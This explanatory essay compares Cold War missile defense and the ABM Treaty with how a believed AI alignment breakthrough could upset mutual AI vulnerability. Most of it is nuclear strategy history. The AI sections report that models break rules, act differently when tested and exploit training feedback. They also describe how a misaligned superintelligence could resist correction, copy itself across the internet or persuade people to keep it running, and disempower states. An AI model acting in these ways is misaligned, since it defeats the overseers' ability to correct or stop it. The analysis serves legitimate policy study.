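# Missile defense and the ABM Treaty as an analogy for escaping mutual AI vulnerability

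## Mutual vulnerability among nuclear states and among AI powers

The missile defense analogy compares the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states during the Cold War with that of states developing powerful artificial intelligence (AI), which is still mostly in the future. For decades the United States and the Soviet Union each held enough nuclear missiles to destroy the other, and many strategists came to believe that a working defense against those missiles would make war more likely. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which kept such defenses small until the United States withdrew in 2002. Some writers on AI suggest a parallel. They argue that fear of losing control of very powerful AI gives states a reason to hold back, so a state that thought it had solved the control problem would lose that reason, and its rivals would have new cause to race or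 attack.

### Deterrence by retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own, as Luisa Rodriguez says in introducing a podcast episode with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani. Even a stronger attacker that hits every target gains nothing from a war that also destroys its own cities.

Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and 100 warheads landing on either one would destroy it as a functioning society. The first state launches a counterforce strike, an attack aimed at the enemy's nuclear weapons to reduce its retaliation, and eliminates 800 of them. The victim still has 200 warheads, twice as many as it needs to destroy the attacker, and fires them back. Strategists call retaliation with the surviving forces a second strike. Both governments can work this out in advance, so neither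 has a reason to attack. This condition, in which each state can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, is called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

Deterrence in the example depends on the 200 surviving weapons. Nuclear states therefore put some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, which an enemy cannot easily find. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND Corporation project, Mazarr argues that guaranteed retaliation was the true source of the nuclear peace, although both superpowers also explored forces suited to striking first. A real second strike would probably be less orderly than the arithmetic implies. With command posts and communications damaged, the victim might fire late, in small groups and at poorly chosen targets, which strategists call a ragged retaliation.

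If a first strike could eliminate 950 of a country's 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 would be too few to destroy the attacker. In a crisis, the country's leaders would feel pressure to fire before they lost their weapons, and in peacetime they would want to build more. This situation lacks both crisis stability, in which neither side has an incentive to strike first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, in which neither has an incentive to build more weapons in response to the other's forces. Arms control rests on the idea that rivals can share an interest in both kinds of stability. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who treated war as a game in which adversaries can both gain by cooperating.

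Missile defense systems destroy ballistic missiles or their warheads in flight. Many strategists saw these systems as a threat because one that could never stop 1,000 warheads might still stop the smaller number left after its owner had attacked the enemy's nuclear force.

### Alignment and loss of control

Superintelligence, which does not exist yet, is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that estimates have since moved much closer, with many specialists now expecting AI of about human level within a decade. AI coding agents already play a crucial part in engineering new AI systems, which may be an early stage of a feedback loop, often called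 an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its controllers intend, whoever they are, so a system that faithfully serves a dictator is aligned in this sense. Alignment is difficult because developers train modern systems by rewarding the behavior they want rather than writing out the systems' goals, and a capable system may find an unintended way to earn the reward. Good behavior in training is also weak evidence of a system's motives, since many different goals can produce the same conduct until circumstances change. Rendall and colleagues stress that the system need not be hostile. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after someone has switched the system off, so a system with slightly wrong goals could still have strong reasons to resist correction.

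If that resistance succeeds, the result is loss of control, meaning people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that severe enough disruption could cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists malfunction as a possible trigger alongside misalignment, which implies that even a perfect alignment method would not remove all of the danger.

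As of late 2026, alignment research lags behind AI capabilities. Rendall and colleagues cite summer 2026 incident reports from OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and others as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Leading models can also often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently when they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes early signs that more capable systems are more likely to exploit the feedback process that trains them, and calls it unclear whether existing lines of research will suffice.

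*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes the more radical view that no one can verify alignment in a model and training cannot solve it once and for all, because it changes with the environment in which people use the system. If that is right, no state will ever have alignment the way it has a submarine, but a state could still believe that it does. A perceived alignment breakthrough is a method that a state believes, rightly or wrongly, will let it control AI much more capable than any it controls now. That belief is enough to matter strategically, because governments act on what they believe. Mazarr similarly argues that perceptions of the overall AI balance will matter at least as much as reality.

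### What AI powers have to fear

Mutual AI vulnerability is the condition in which each AI power could suffer grave harm from its own AI escaping control or from a rival's AI, whether or not the rival controls it.

A state's own AI is most dangerous when humans oversee it least. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) place this point in an "intelligence recursion," or fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems have broad license to design their successors. By then, people may be unable to shut the AI down. Rendall and colleagues note that a superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

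Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if the United States built an artificial superintelligence (ASI) and failed to control it, the system could disempower both the United States and China. Beijing would see that outcome as no better than an American victory. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the allies of a state that began a recursion to be gravely concerned.

The remaining danger is that the rival succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might undermine nuclear deterrence. Theorists suggest it might do so by improving missile defense, finding all of an adversary's nuclear weapons at once, or disabling its command networks. In this scenario AI might build actual missile defenses, whereas the analogy claims that an alignment method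 could itself act like a shield.

Analysts disagree about how overwhelming the rival's advantage would be. Delaney reports the counterargument that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a nuclear arsenal, because command systems can run without connecting to outside networks and an attempt to disable the launchers might leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so neither side would ever have an absolute advantage. Delaney nonetheless puts the chance at about 70 percent that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. China would feel vulnerable if it expected this, even if the expectation were wrong. The 70 percent figure is one analyst's judgment, and there are no data on superintelligence to check it against.

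The danger from a rival that keeps control of its AI is the only one with a close nuclear counterpart. The alignment problem has no nuclear equivalent, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. Nuclear security depends on controlling people through chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers. The essay also describes a difference in what rivals can detect. After the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive traces of it on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still doubted the news. Rivals are unlikely to have a comparable way to detect the first superintelligence.

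### The comparison and its untested parts

In this analogy, an alignment method corresponds to missile defense because each is meant to protect its owner from a disaster that had given the owner reason for restraint. That disaster is retaliation in the nuclear case and loss of control in the AI case. A bid for AI dominance, an attempt to get so far ahead that rivals can no longer resist, corresponds to a first strike. These pairings still need testing, and each has an obvious weak point. Unlike missile defense, which stops an enemy's missiles, an alignment method works on its owner's systems and leaves the rival's untouched. Retaliation requires an enemy's decision, but an AI could escape control without any enemy being involved. Fear of that outcome would produce self-deterrence, which is restraint from fear of what one's own action would do to oneself. A nuclear first strike is over in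 hours, while a bid for dominance could take months or years and might look like ordinary research for most of that time.

Even the assumption that fear of losing control restrains states is contested. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it can, because a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest once the harm from losing control is great enough relative to the other stakes. It also argues that the perceived harm has been rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the new network of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows concern more than restraint, since a government can found a safety institute and keep developing more powerful AI.

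*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite result for a race already under way. In a simplified version of its argument, let V be the prize for deploying advanced AI first, I the cost of the investment, S what the runner-up receives, p the probability of a catastrophe and D the harm it does to each state. A state that deploys first can expect V − I − pD. A state that waits while its rival deploys can expect S − pD, because the catastrophe would harm it too. The gain from going first is therefore V − I − S, which does not depend on p or D. If this gain is positive, states race even when V − I − pD is negative, and a larger D widens the range of cases in which they race at an expected loss.

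The result depends on the rival deploying no matter what the other side does. If the rival would hold back in response to restraint, waiting avoids the catastrophe altogether, and the size of D matters again. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model Tan discusses, look at the earlier stage, when both sides can still choose whether to race. They find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The analogy needs something like that situation, because under Tan's assumptions fear of a shared catastrophe restrains neither side, and a perceived alignment breakthrough would have no such restraint to remove.

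Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. The best known involves Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD) in 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja have since called that parallel pedagogical, because MAD works through retaliation and MAIM through preemption.

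Very little published work makes the narrower comparison between alignment and missile defense, and hardly any develops it in full. Rendall and colleagues come close when they warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, but the nuclear precedent they cite is complacency about deterrence, and they don't mention missile defense there. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, questions whether solving alignment would end the danger. By contrast, the missile half of the argument can draw on decades of strategic debate and a treaty.

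## Why a defense against missiles can weaken deterrence

Many critics of missile defense doubted that it would work. A separate argument holds that it could be dangerous even if it did:

1. Each nuclear state refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate.
2. A shield reduces the harm its owner expects from retaliation.
3. The other state must then build more weapons, or else fear a first strike and perhaps attack before the shield is ready.

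The best-known official advocate of this argument was Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s. Its opponents included the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Soviet premier.

### Retaliation as the source of peace

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara used the term "assured destruction" for the ability to do unacceptable damage in a second strike. To be deterred, an attacker also had to believe that the other side had this ability and would use it. McNamara estimated that 400 American weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200. He believed that the Soviet Union needed the same ability. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* (winter 1966–67), he had assumed that it also wanted to deter a first strike and would protect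 its means of doing so.

One objection to relying on retaliation is moral. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, argued in "The Case for Missile Defense" (1969) that a government should put protecting its own people ahead of perfecting its ability to kill the other side's. He later popularized the acronym MAD to mock the opposing view. In a televised speech on 23 March 1983 (*Address on Defense and National Security*), President Ronald Reagan similarly asked, "Wouldn't it be better to save lives than to avenge them?", although he granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades. The usual answer is that a shield saves lives only if there is a war, so its value depends on whether it makes war more likely.

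Payne (2021), in *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era*, argues that the theory itself greatly overstates how reliably the threat of destroying a society will deter any sensible opponent. He notes that American policy moved away from the theory. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger judged the credibility of a massive American response to a limited attack "close to zero," and by the mid-1980s the United States had openly stopped basing deterrence on threats to Soviet population and industry. Payne adds that today's adversaries differ too much in outlook and weaponry for one Cold War formula to work against them all.

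Most of this evidence concerns limited attacks. A Soviet leader might have doubted that Washington would destroy Moscow over one warhead fired in Europe, but still been sure that Washington would retaliate for an attack on a thousand American missile silos. The case against missile defense depends only on the fear of retaliation for an all-out strike.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, objects that the theory assumes only two nuclear powers. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World* (2026), he argues that once the United States, Russia and China are nuclear peers, any two of them together could gain the ability to disarm the third. If one attacker can eliminate 800 of a victim's 1,000 warheads, two might eliminate 950, leaving 50, too few to destroy either attacker. Peters concludes that the United States needs more offensive weapons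 and missile defenses at home.

A shield built against two rivals also works against each of them separately. If the United States were strong enough to withstand Russia and China together, it might be able to disarm either one alone. Peters partly concedes this, writing that the other two might see a state in that position as "destabilizing and highly threatening," and that stability among three powers may require political action as well as weapons. His objection shows that mutual vulnerability is harder to maintain among three states than between two, but a balance that includes shields is also harder to maintain among three.

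### What a shield does for its owner

McNamara's memorandum estimated the effect of Nike-X, a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptor missiles then in development. One version would have given 25 American cities their own close defenses and the other 50, both beneath a thinner defense of the whole country. The table gives its estimates of American deaths in an all-out nuclear war in 1976, in millions.

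| American cities with close defenses | Soviet Union strikes first, no Soviet buildup | United States strikes first, no Soviet buildup | Soviet Union strikes first, after Soviet buildup | United States strikes first, after Soviet buildup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 90 | 75 |
| 50 | 10 | 5 | 75 | 70 |

The figures hold only if the interceptors work well, and McNamara warned that deaths could be considerably higher if they did not. Soviet planners would have cared most about an American first strike. Without a shield, a president considering one had to expect 80 million American deaths. With 50 cities defended and no Soviet countermeasures to the shield, the expected toll fell to 5 million. That would still be a catastrophe, but Moscow could no longer be certain that the prospect of it would stop a president in a desperate crisis.

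A missile shield protects its owner better after a first strike, because the other side has fewer warheads left to fire. Suppose two states have 1,000 warheads each, and one has a shield that stops 60 percent of incoming warheads. Suppose also that 100 warheads are enough to destroy the shield's owner. If the other state fires all 1,000, 400 get through. But if the owner strikes first and destroys 800, the other state can fire only 200, and 80 get through, too few to destroy the owner. A defense can therefore look like preparation for a first strike even when its owner wants it only for protection.

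The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, thought missile defense would strengthen deterrence. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966), their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told President Lyndon Johnson that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. Wheeler reasoned that deterrence was a state of mind as well as a matter of technology, and that a defense would make Soviet planners less certain an attack could succeed. Peters similarly argues today that if stability means neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, defenses are stabilizing because they make an attack less likely to work.

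A shield makes an attack on its owner less attractive, but it also reduces the damage its owner would suffer in retaliation for striking first. Stability in Peters's sense requires that neither side gain from going first. His claim holds if the shield's owner would never attack and its rival is sure of that, but McNamara argued that no Soviet planner could be sure.

Defending missile silos rather than cities protects the ability to retaliate, so it can strengthen deterrence without making the owner's cities safe. McNamara was open to this use. The memorandum estimated that if the Soviet threat was greater than intelligence agencies expected, only 90 of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles would survive an attack in 1974. A light version of Nike-X would raise that number to 280. But even the light version would give cities some protection. Before any Soviet reaction to the deployment, it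 would cut American deaths after an American first strike from 80 million to 65 million.

### More weapons on the other side

McNamara expected the Soviet Union to respond to a heavy American missile defense by adding missiles. In his San Francisco speech, released by the U.S. Department of Defense as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he called this pattern the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon." The memorandum estimated that 200 new mobile missiles would be enough to counter the 25-city defense and 650 to counter the 50-city one. As the table shows, the buildup would raise American deaths after an American first strike back to 75 or 70 million. This is arms-race instability, and it could occur without either government coming close to war.

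If the Soviet Union struck first, the 50-city defense would cut American deaths from 100 million to 75 million, even after the Soviet buildup. It would therefore reduce the expected number of deaths as long as it raised the probability of such a war by less than a third. McNamara thought the reduction in deaths was too small to justify the cost. In Austin he predicted two decades of escalation that would cost each side $30–40 billion and leave neither better off.

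The disagreement in Austin was about how the Soviet Union would respond. Johnson asked whether the United States would be better off if Moscow did not react. McNamara agreed that it would, but called such restraint "inconceivable." Wheeler answered that nobody could predict the reaction with confidence, and that any buildup would divert Soviet resources from other uses. Peters makes the second point about the present, arguing that money Russia and China spend on defeating an American shield cannot go toward rebuilding an army or preparing to take Taiwan.

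McNamara's own cost estimates give Wheeler some support. If Soviet leaders thought 22 million American deaths were enough to deter Washington, they could offset four dollars of American defense with one dollar of new missiles. At 44 million deaths the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend about $1.67 for each American dollar. McNamara told Johnson that Moscow would want to restore a threat of about 80 million deaths. At that level the buildup would cost more than the defense, so his prediction depended on Soviet leaders being determined to pay for it.

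The action-reaction argument is strongest against a rival that can afford to respond. In the same San Francisco speech in which he warned against a heavy shield, McNamara announced a light one aimed at China, which could not afford to respond. China was expected to have only a few dozen long-range missiles by the mid-1970s. According to the memorandum, the light shield would cut estimated American deaths from an attack by 75 Chinese missiles from 10 million to 1 million, and modest further spending was expected to keep it ahead of Chinese missiles well beyond 1985. From Beijing's point of view, the shield threatened to cancel the Chinese deterrent altogether.

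Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, rejected the claim that defenses cause arms races. At a London news conference in February 1967, he said that systems which deter an attack prevent "the annihilation of people," as Anderson (1967) reported in *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*. In private he was less categorical. According to notes in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), he told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, and foreign secretary, George Brown, that he fully understood that one side's defenses prompted the other to build new offensive weapons. He objected to McNamara's reasoning that offense was the better buy, calling it a concern with "killing people in the cheapest possible way," and predicted that money saved on defense would go into more missiles.

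That prediction identified a gap in a ban on defenses alone. When Kosygin met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, he said that offensive weapons had caused far more international tension than defenses had. Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* records that Kosygin would consider limits if they covered both offensive and defensive weapons, and that McNamara replied that he wanted both too. By then Kosygin and McNamara disagreed more about the morality of the argument than about how it worked.

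Peters denies this mechanism, arguing that American defenses have not set off arms races, a claim to be tested against the record after 2002. He quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary: "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build." Brown's remark is evidence that American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint, but it does not show that an American shield would have no effect on the size of a rival's arsenal. Peters himself says that a good shield would force an enemy who wanted to hit a handful of American targets to fire dozens or hundreds of missiles. An enemy who accepted that reasoning would have a motive to own more missiles.

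### Fear of a first strike

It takes a rival years to build the extra missiles needed to overcome a defense. If a crisis comes before then, the rival may fear a first strike and feel pressure to fire first, which threatens crisis stability.

Reagan acknowledged this problem in the speech that launched his missile defense program. He said that if defensive systems were paired with offensive ones, "they can be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy." That pairing already existed, since he had promoted new B-1 bombers and the construction of one Trident missile submarine a year earlier in the same speech. Soviet leader Yuri Andropov replied in an interview with *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper. He called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union," according to Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, and argued that offensive and defensive weapons could not be considered separately.

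Andropov had an interest in making the American program look sinister, and his government had built its own missile defense around Moscow. But American planners had reasoned in much the same way about the Moscow defense, even though each government regarded its own as protection. McNamara worried most about a Soviet Union with accurate multiple-warhead missiles, which would destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos, and thousands of interceptors, which would stop much of what remained.

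Peters replies that there is no evidence that a well-defended state is more likely to attack. He writes that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union during the first 15 years of the Cold War and chose not to. This is a fair point about American conduct, but it is only one case. It also does little to reassure a rival, since the Soviet Union did not rely on American goodwill and kept building weapons until the American advantage was gone.

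McNamara's figures also complicate the argument. Without a shield, striking first instead of second would have saved 20 million American lives. With the 50-city defense and no Soviet buildup, it would have saved 5 million, and with the 25-city defense, none. Judged by American deaths alone, a president who thought war was certain would have had less reason to strike first with a shield than without one. The danger was that a shield reduced the American deaths expected from starting a war from 80 million to 15 or 5 million. It also gave the Soviet Union more reason to strike first, because Soviet retaliation would be weakest if it waited.

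The idea that a rival might attack before the shield is finished has the least support. The 50-city defense would have taken until 1975 to complete, so Moscow would have had years to respond. But the United States could still have retaliated in full during those years, so a Soviet nuclear attack to prevent the shield would have been as suicidal as any other. Such an attack makes sense only to a government that considers the completed shield as bad as war. Moscow could have responded to the same fear much more safely by building more missiles.

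### A working shield and a believed one

A missile defense can change a rival's behavior before anyone knows whether it works. McNamara told Johnson in Austin that Soviet defenses were "not worth a damn" and that the United States had overreacted to them. By then it had spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other devices to get missiles past interceptors. It was also preparing new submarine missiles, as well as land-based missiles with several separately aimed warheads. American analysts disagreed about whether a second Soviet system, spread across the northwestern approaches to the Soviet Union, was meant to stop missiles or bombers. McNamara still assumed in his planning that the Soviet Union would have some defense around its major cities by the early 1970s.

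He explained in San Francisco that a government responsible for deterrence has to assume the worst plausible case, so it prepares for the missile defense its rival might have. One of the generals in Austin, John McConnell of the Air Force, drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. He said the Soviet effort was not wholly wasted because it had imposed heavy costs on the United States.

A rival that overestimates a missile shield builds too many weapons. The shield's owner, if it makes the same mistake, may take risks in a crisis and, if that leads to war, discover that its cities are unprotected. A shield that both sides know is poor should have little effect.

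### No defense and perfect defense

When neither side has any defense, mutual assured destruction remains stable despite small changes in forces. A state that needs 100 warheads to retaliate and expects 200 to survive can ignore a modest improvement in the enemy's forces. But if deterrence failed, McNamara estimated, a Soviet first strike would kill 100 million Americans. Neither side could stop a missile launched by accident, either.

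Some people on both sides of the Cold War hoped that missile defenses on both sides would make everyone safer. Kosygin told Wilson and Brown that if all countries could perfect their defenses, nuclear war would be "neutralized" and mankind could live in peace. David Packard, a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and a longtime supporter of missile defense, said after Reagan's speech that defenses on both sides would be stabilizing. If both shields were perfect, neither state could gain from a missile attack, and neither would need to retaliate to be safe.

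In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984), the political scientist Charles Glaser set aside whether perfect missile defenses were feasible and argued that they might not stay perfect. Without defenses, a state that finds a way to deliver 100 more warheads gains almost nothing, because both sides can already destroy each other. But if both sides had perfect defenses, the first to get 100 warheads through could destroy its rival without fear of an equal reply. Both would have reason to search for that advantage and to suspect the other of having found it. Glaser also warned that the superpowers might be more willing to fight a conventional war once they no longer feared nuclear weapons.

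Unless both shields come into service together, one state will be protected for a time while the other is exposed. Reagan later proposed to solve this problem by sharing the technology. In McNamara's table, when only the United States has a shield, an American first strike leads to 5 million American deaths instead of 80 million.

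## The ABM Treaty and what followed it

The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses for 30 years. Before, during and after that period, most governments that faced a rival's defenses, or plans for them, worked on ways to get their own weapons through. It is harder to say how much of that work they would have done anyway.

### The terms of the treaty

At Glassboro in 1967, Kosygin had wanted to limit offensive and defensive weapons together. By the time formal talks were under way, the two sides had traded positions. According to NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, the Soviet Union proposed to discuss only missile defenses, while the United States insisted on at least beginning to limit offensive weapons too. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles and the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*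 (1972), the ABM Treaty's full name. Each side promised not to deploy a defense of its whole territory, or even to provide "a base for such a defense." The main working terms were:

- Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area.
- Neither side could develop, test or deploy defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.
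- Neither side could give other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles, or test them for that purpose.
- Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means," chiefly its own satellites and radars. Neither could interfere with these or deliberately hide from them.
- Either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

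The treaty also restricted radars. A large radar takes years to build, but interceptors can be added quickly, so a radar deep inside a country could be the first step toward a nationwide defense. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to be on the country's edge and face outward.

The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* explains that these limits left each country's retaliatory missiles able to get through. In the treaty's preamble, the two governments also said that limiting defenses would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms." The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow. The United States chose to defend missile silos in North Dakota, and operated that site for only about a year in the mid-1970s.

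### Moscow, Tallinn and multiple warheads

The American response to Soviet missile defenses is the clearest early case of a state reacting to a rival's defenses. The Soviet system around Moscow began limited service in 1967 and grew to 64 nuclear-armed interceptors. Hans Kristensen and two colleagues report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2004) that Soviet engineers first designed the system to stop as many as eight warheads at once, but that by 1968 the requirement had fallen to a single warhead or a single strike.

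Some American officials saw early on how weak the Soviet missile defense was. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council Staff* (1966) advised the White House that a very small number of missiles would probably overwhelm it. Decoys and chaff (clouds of radar-reflecting strips) would make each American missile look like 7 to 21 separate targets.

The Pentagon nonetheless planned for a much stronger Soviet defense. Keeny describes a worst case that McNamara used in deciding on Poseidon, a new submarine missile. It assumed 4,500 Soviet interceptors, while the Soviet Union was building launchers for about 64. It also assumed that a Soviet first strike would destroy every Minuteman, that all American decoys would fail and that no bomber would get through. Even in that case, McNamara concluded, Poseidon would let the United States come close to assured destruction.

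Planners called this kind of assumption the "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defense stronger than the highest intelligence estimate. Sankaran (2025), in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, cites former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith on the result: by the late 1960s, American forces could destroy half of the Soviet population and 80 percent of its industry. The Defense Department had judged that destroying 20 percent of the population and half of the industry would be enough to deter.

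American analysts disputed the purpose of the second Soviet system, called Tallinn after the Estonian city where they first detected it. Its launchers seemed best suited to shooting down fast, high-flying bombers, but American B-52s could attack at low altitude, so some analysts suspected that the real targets were ballistic missiles. By May 1966 the CIA was almost certain that Tallinn was an air defense system, yet in a memorandum the same year McNamara saw a "probable emphasis on ABM." In late 1967 the Air Force still credited the system with significant ability against missiles. About six months later the new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, told Johnson that such an ability "now appears unlikely."

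The mistake helped the case for an American missile defense. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs cited Tallinn, a Soviet air defense system, as a reason to build one.

The main American countermeasures were decoys and multiple warheads. Decoys are easier to attribute to missile defenses, because a missile needs them only if something is trying to shoot down its warheads. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* recounts that Air Force work on decoys sped up in 1961 as intelligence estimates of Soviet defenses changed.

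Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads, each with its own target. They can exhaust a defense by giving it more warheads to shoot at. They can also let one missile destroy several enemy silos, which makes them useful for a counterforce strike whether or not the enemy has a defense.

Krepon's *Why MIRV?* collects the conflicting explanations that officials and strategists gave for MIRVs. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told Congress in 1969 that the United States had to hedge against Soviet defenses, including the Tallinn system. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter testified the same year that MIRVs were "not a reaction to ABM" but a way to hit many dispersed targets. A later history by Ron Tammen traces the idea of putting MIRVs on Minuteman missiles to 1962–63, when planners wanted to cover more targets cheaply. In a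 2016 post on Arms Control Wonk, Krepon named two main causes, the general Soviet challenge and the American embrace of counterforce.

Military budgets also contributed to the adoption of multiple warheads. The Stimson Center's *The Lure & Pitfalls of MIRVs* describes how Air Force staff turned to them only after losing the argument for more Minuteman missiles. Soviet defenses had a clearer effect on the design of the Poseidon missile. The Navy office in charge wanted to avoid a heavy warhead developed jointly with the Air Force, and it won approval for small warheads partly because a missile carrying up to 14 of them would be better at getting past interceptors.

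The treaty offers a rough test of these explanations. In 1974 Senator Stuart Symington asked Defense Secretary James Schlesinger why the country needed MIRVs if the Soviet Union had no missile defense. Schlesinger answered, "We would not deploy it in the absence of ABM." But the treaty had already capped Soviet defenses at a level that American missiles could easily overwhelm, and the United States kept deploying MIRVs. Schlesinger's reason was that the Soviet Union might break the treaty.

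The interim agreement of 1972 did not limit multiple warheads (MIRVs), and by the mid-1970s the American force of about 1,000 land-based missiles carried some 2,200 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs on land in 1975 and had moved far ahead by the early 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*. The United States had almost no missile defense in those years, so the Soviet buildup must have had causes other than the need to overcome one.

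Soviet defenses therefore helped start the American MIRV program and gave officials their best public argument for it, but they do not explain why it continued. The MIRVs remained after the treaty removed most of the defenses that had helped justify them, and the treaty did not curb the offensive arms race, contrary to its preamble.

### Britain's answer to the Moscow defenses

Soviet defenses that could not stop an American attack were still a serious problem for Britain. Each of its four missile submarines carried 16 American-built Polaris missiles with three warheads each. If only one submarine was at sea when war began, its 48 warheads would have faced 64 interceptors, and the treaty allowed Moscow 100.

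In 1972 the Ministry of Defence studied the problem because it feared that Polaris would become ineffective, according to *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a history by the anti-nuclear campaign group Scottish CND. The government decided that year to develop a new front end for the missiles, with decoys and with warheads hardened against the radiation from nuclear interceptors. According to the National Security Archive, difficult negotiations with Washington led the British to develop their own design, at first called Super Antelope. The project, later known as Chevaline, entered service in 1982. A minister put its cost at about £1,000 million in Hansard (1982), the record of Parliament. A critic in the House of Lords suggested that the original estimate had been less than £450 million.

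By then the Soviet Union had temporarily cut its Moscow interceptors from 64 to 32 while it upgraded the system. Britain had spent a decade preparing for that defense.

Chevaline is the most direct evidence of a missile defense prompting a countermeasure, since most of its features served only to get past such defenses. But it also depended on Britain's choice of target. *The British Labour Government and the development of Chevaline, 1974–79* describes a ["Moscow Criterion"](*The British Labour Government and the development of Chevaline, 1974–79* (2010)).

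Under that criterion, British missiles had to be able to penetrate the Moscow defenses even without American support. In 1962, before Moscow had missile defenses, British intelligence officials set two standards for unacceptable damage, the destruction of five cities or of twenty, and both included Moscow. Britain could have kept Polaris as it was if it had been content to threaten other cities.

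### The Soviet answer to the Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan's 1983 speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on missile defenses, some of them based in space. The United States never deployed these defenses, so Soviet leaders were reacting to a plan. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) reconstructs their reaction from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry.

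At first the Soviet Union tried to match the American program. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large sets of projects, one for ground-based defenses and one for weapons in space. The projects were meant to produce the technology for a multilayered shield by 1995, without a commitment to deploy it. Skif-DM, a prototype spacecraft for an anti-satellite laser, launched in May 1987 without a working weapon and failed to reach orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

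Soviet planners then turned to ways of defeating a shield. After Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, failed to agree at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting plans included:

- engines that burned out sooner, which would give interceptors less time to hit a rising missile;
- missiles that rotated in flight, to spread the heat from a laser;
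- missiles with five to ten separate second stages, which would create many targets early in flight;
- decoys, maneuvering warheads and gliding warheads;
- weapons to destroy the satellites on which the shield would depend.

Most of the planned Soviet countermeasures to US missile defense used proven technology and cost relatively little. The Soviet Union deployed one upgraded anti-satellite system in 1991 but none of the planned missile countermeasures. These were contingency plans in case the United States left the ABM Treaty or talks on cutting offensive weapons failed.

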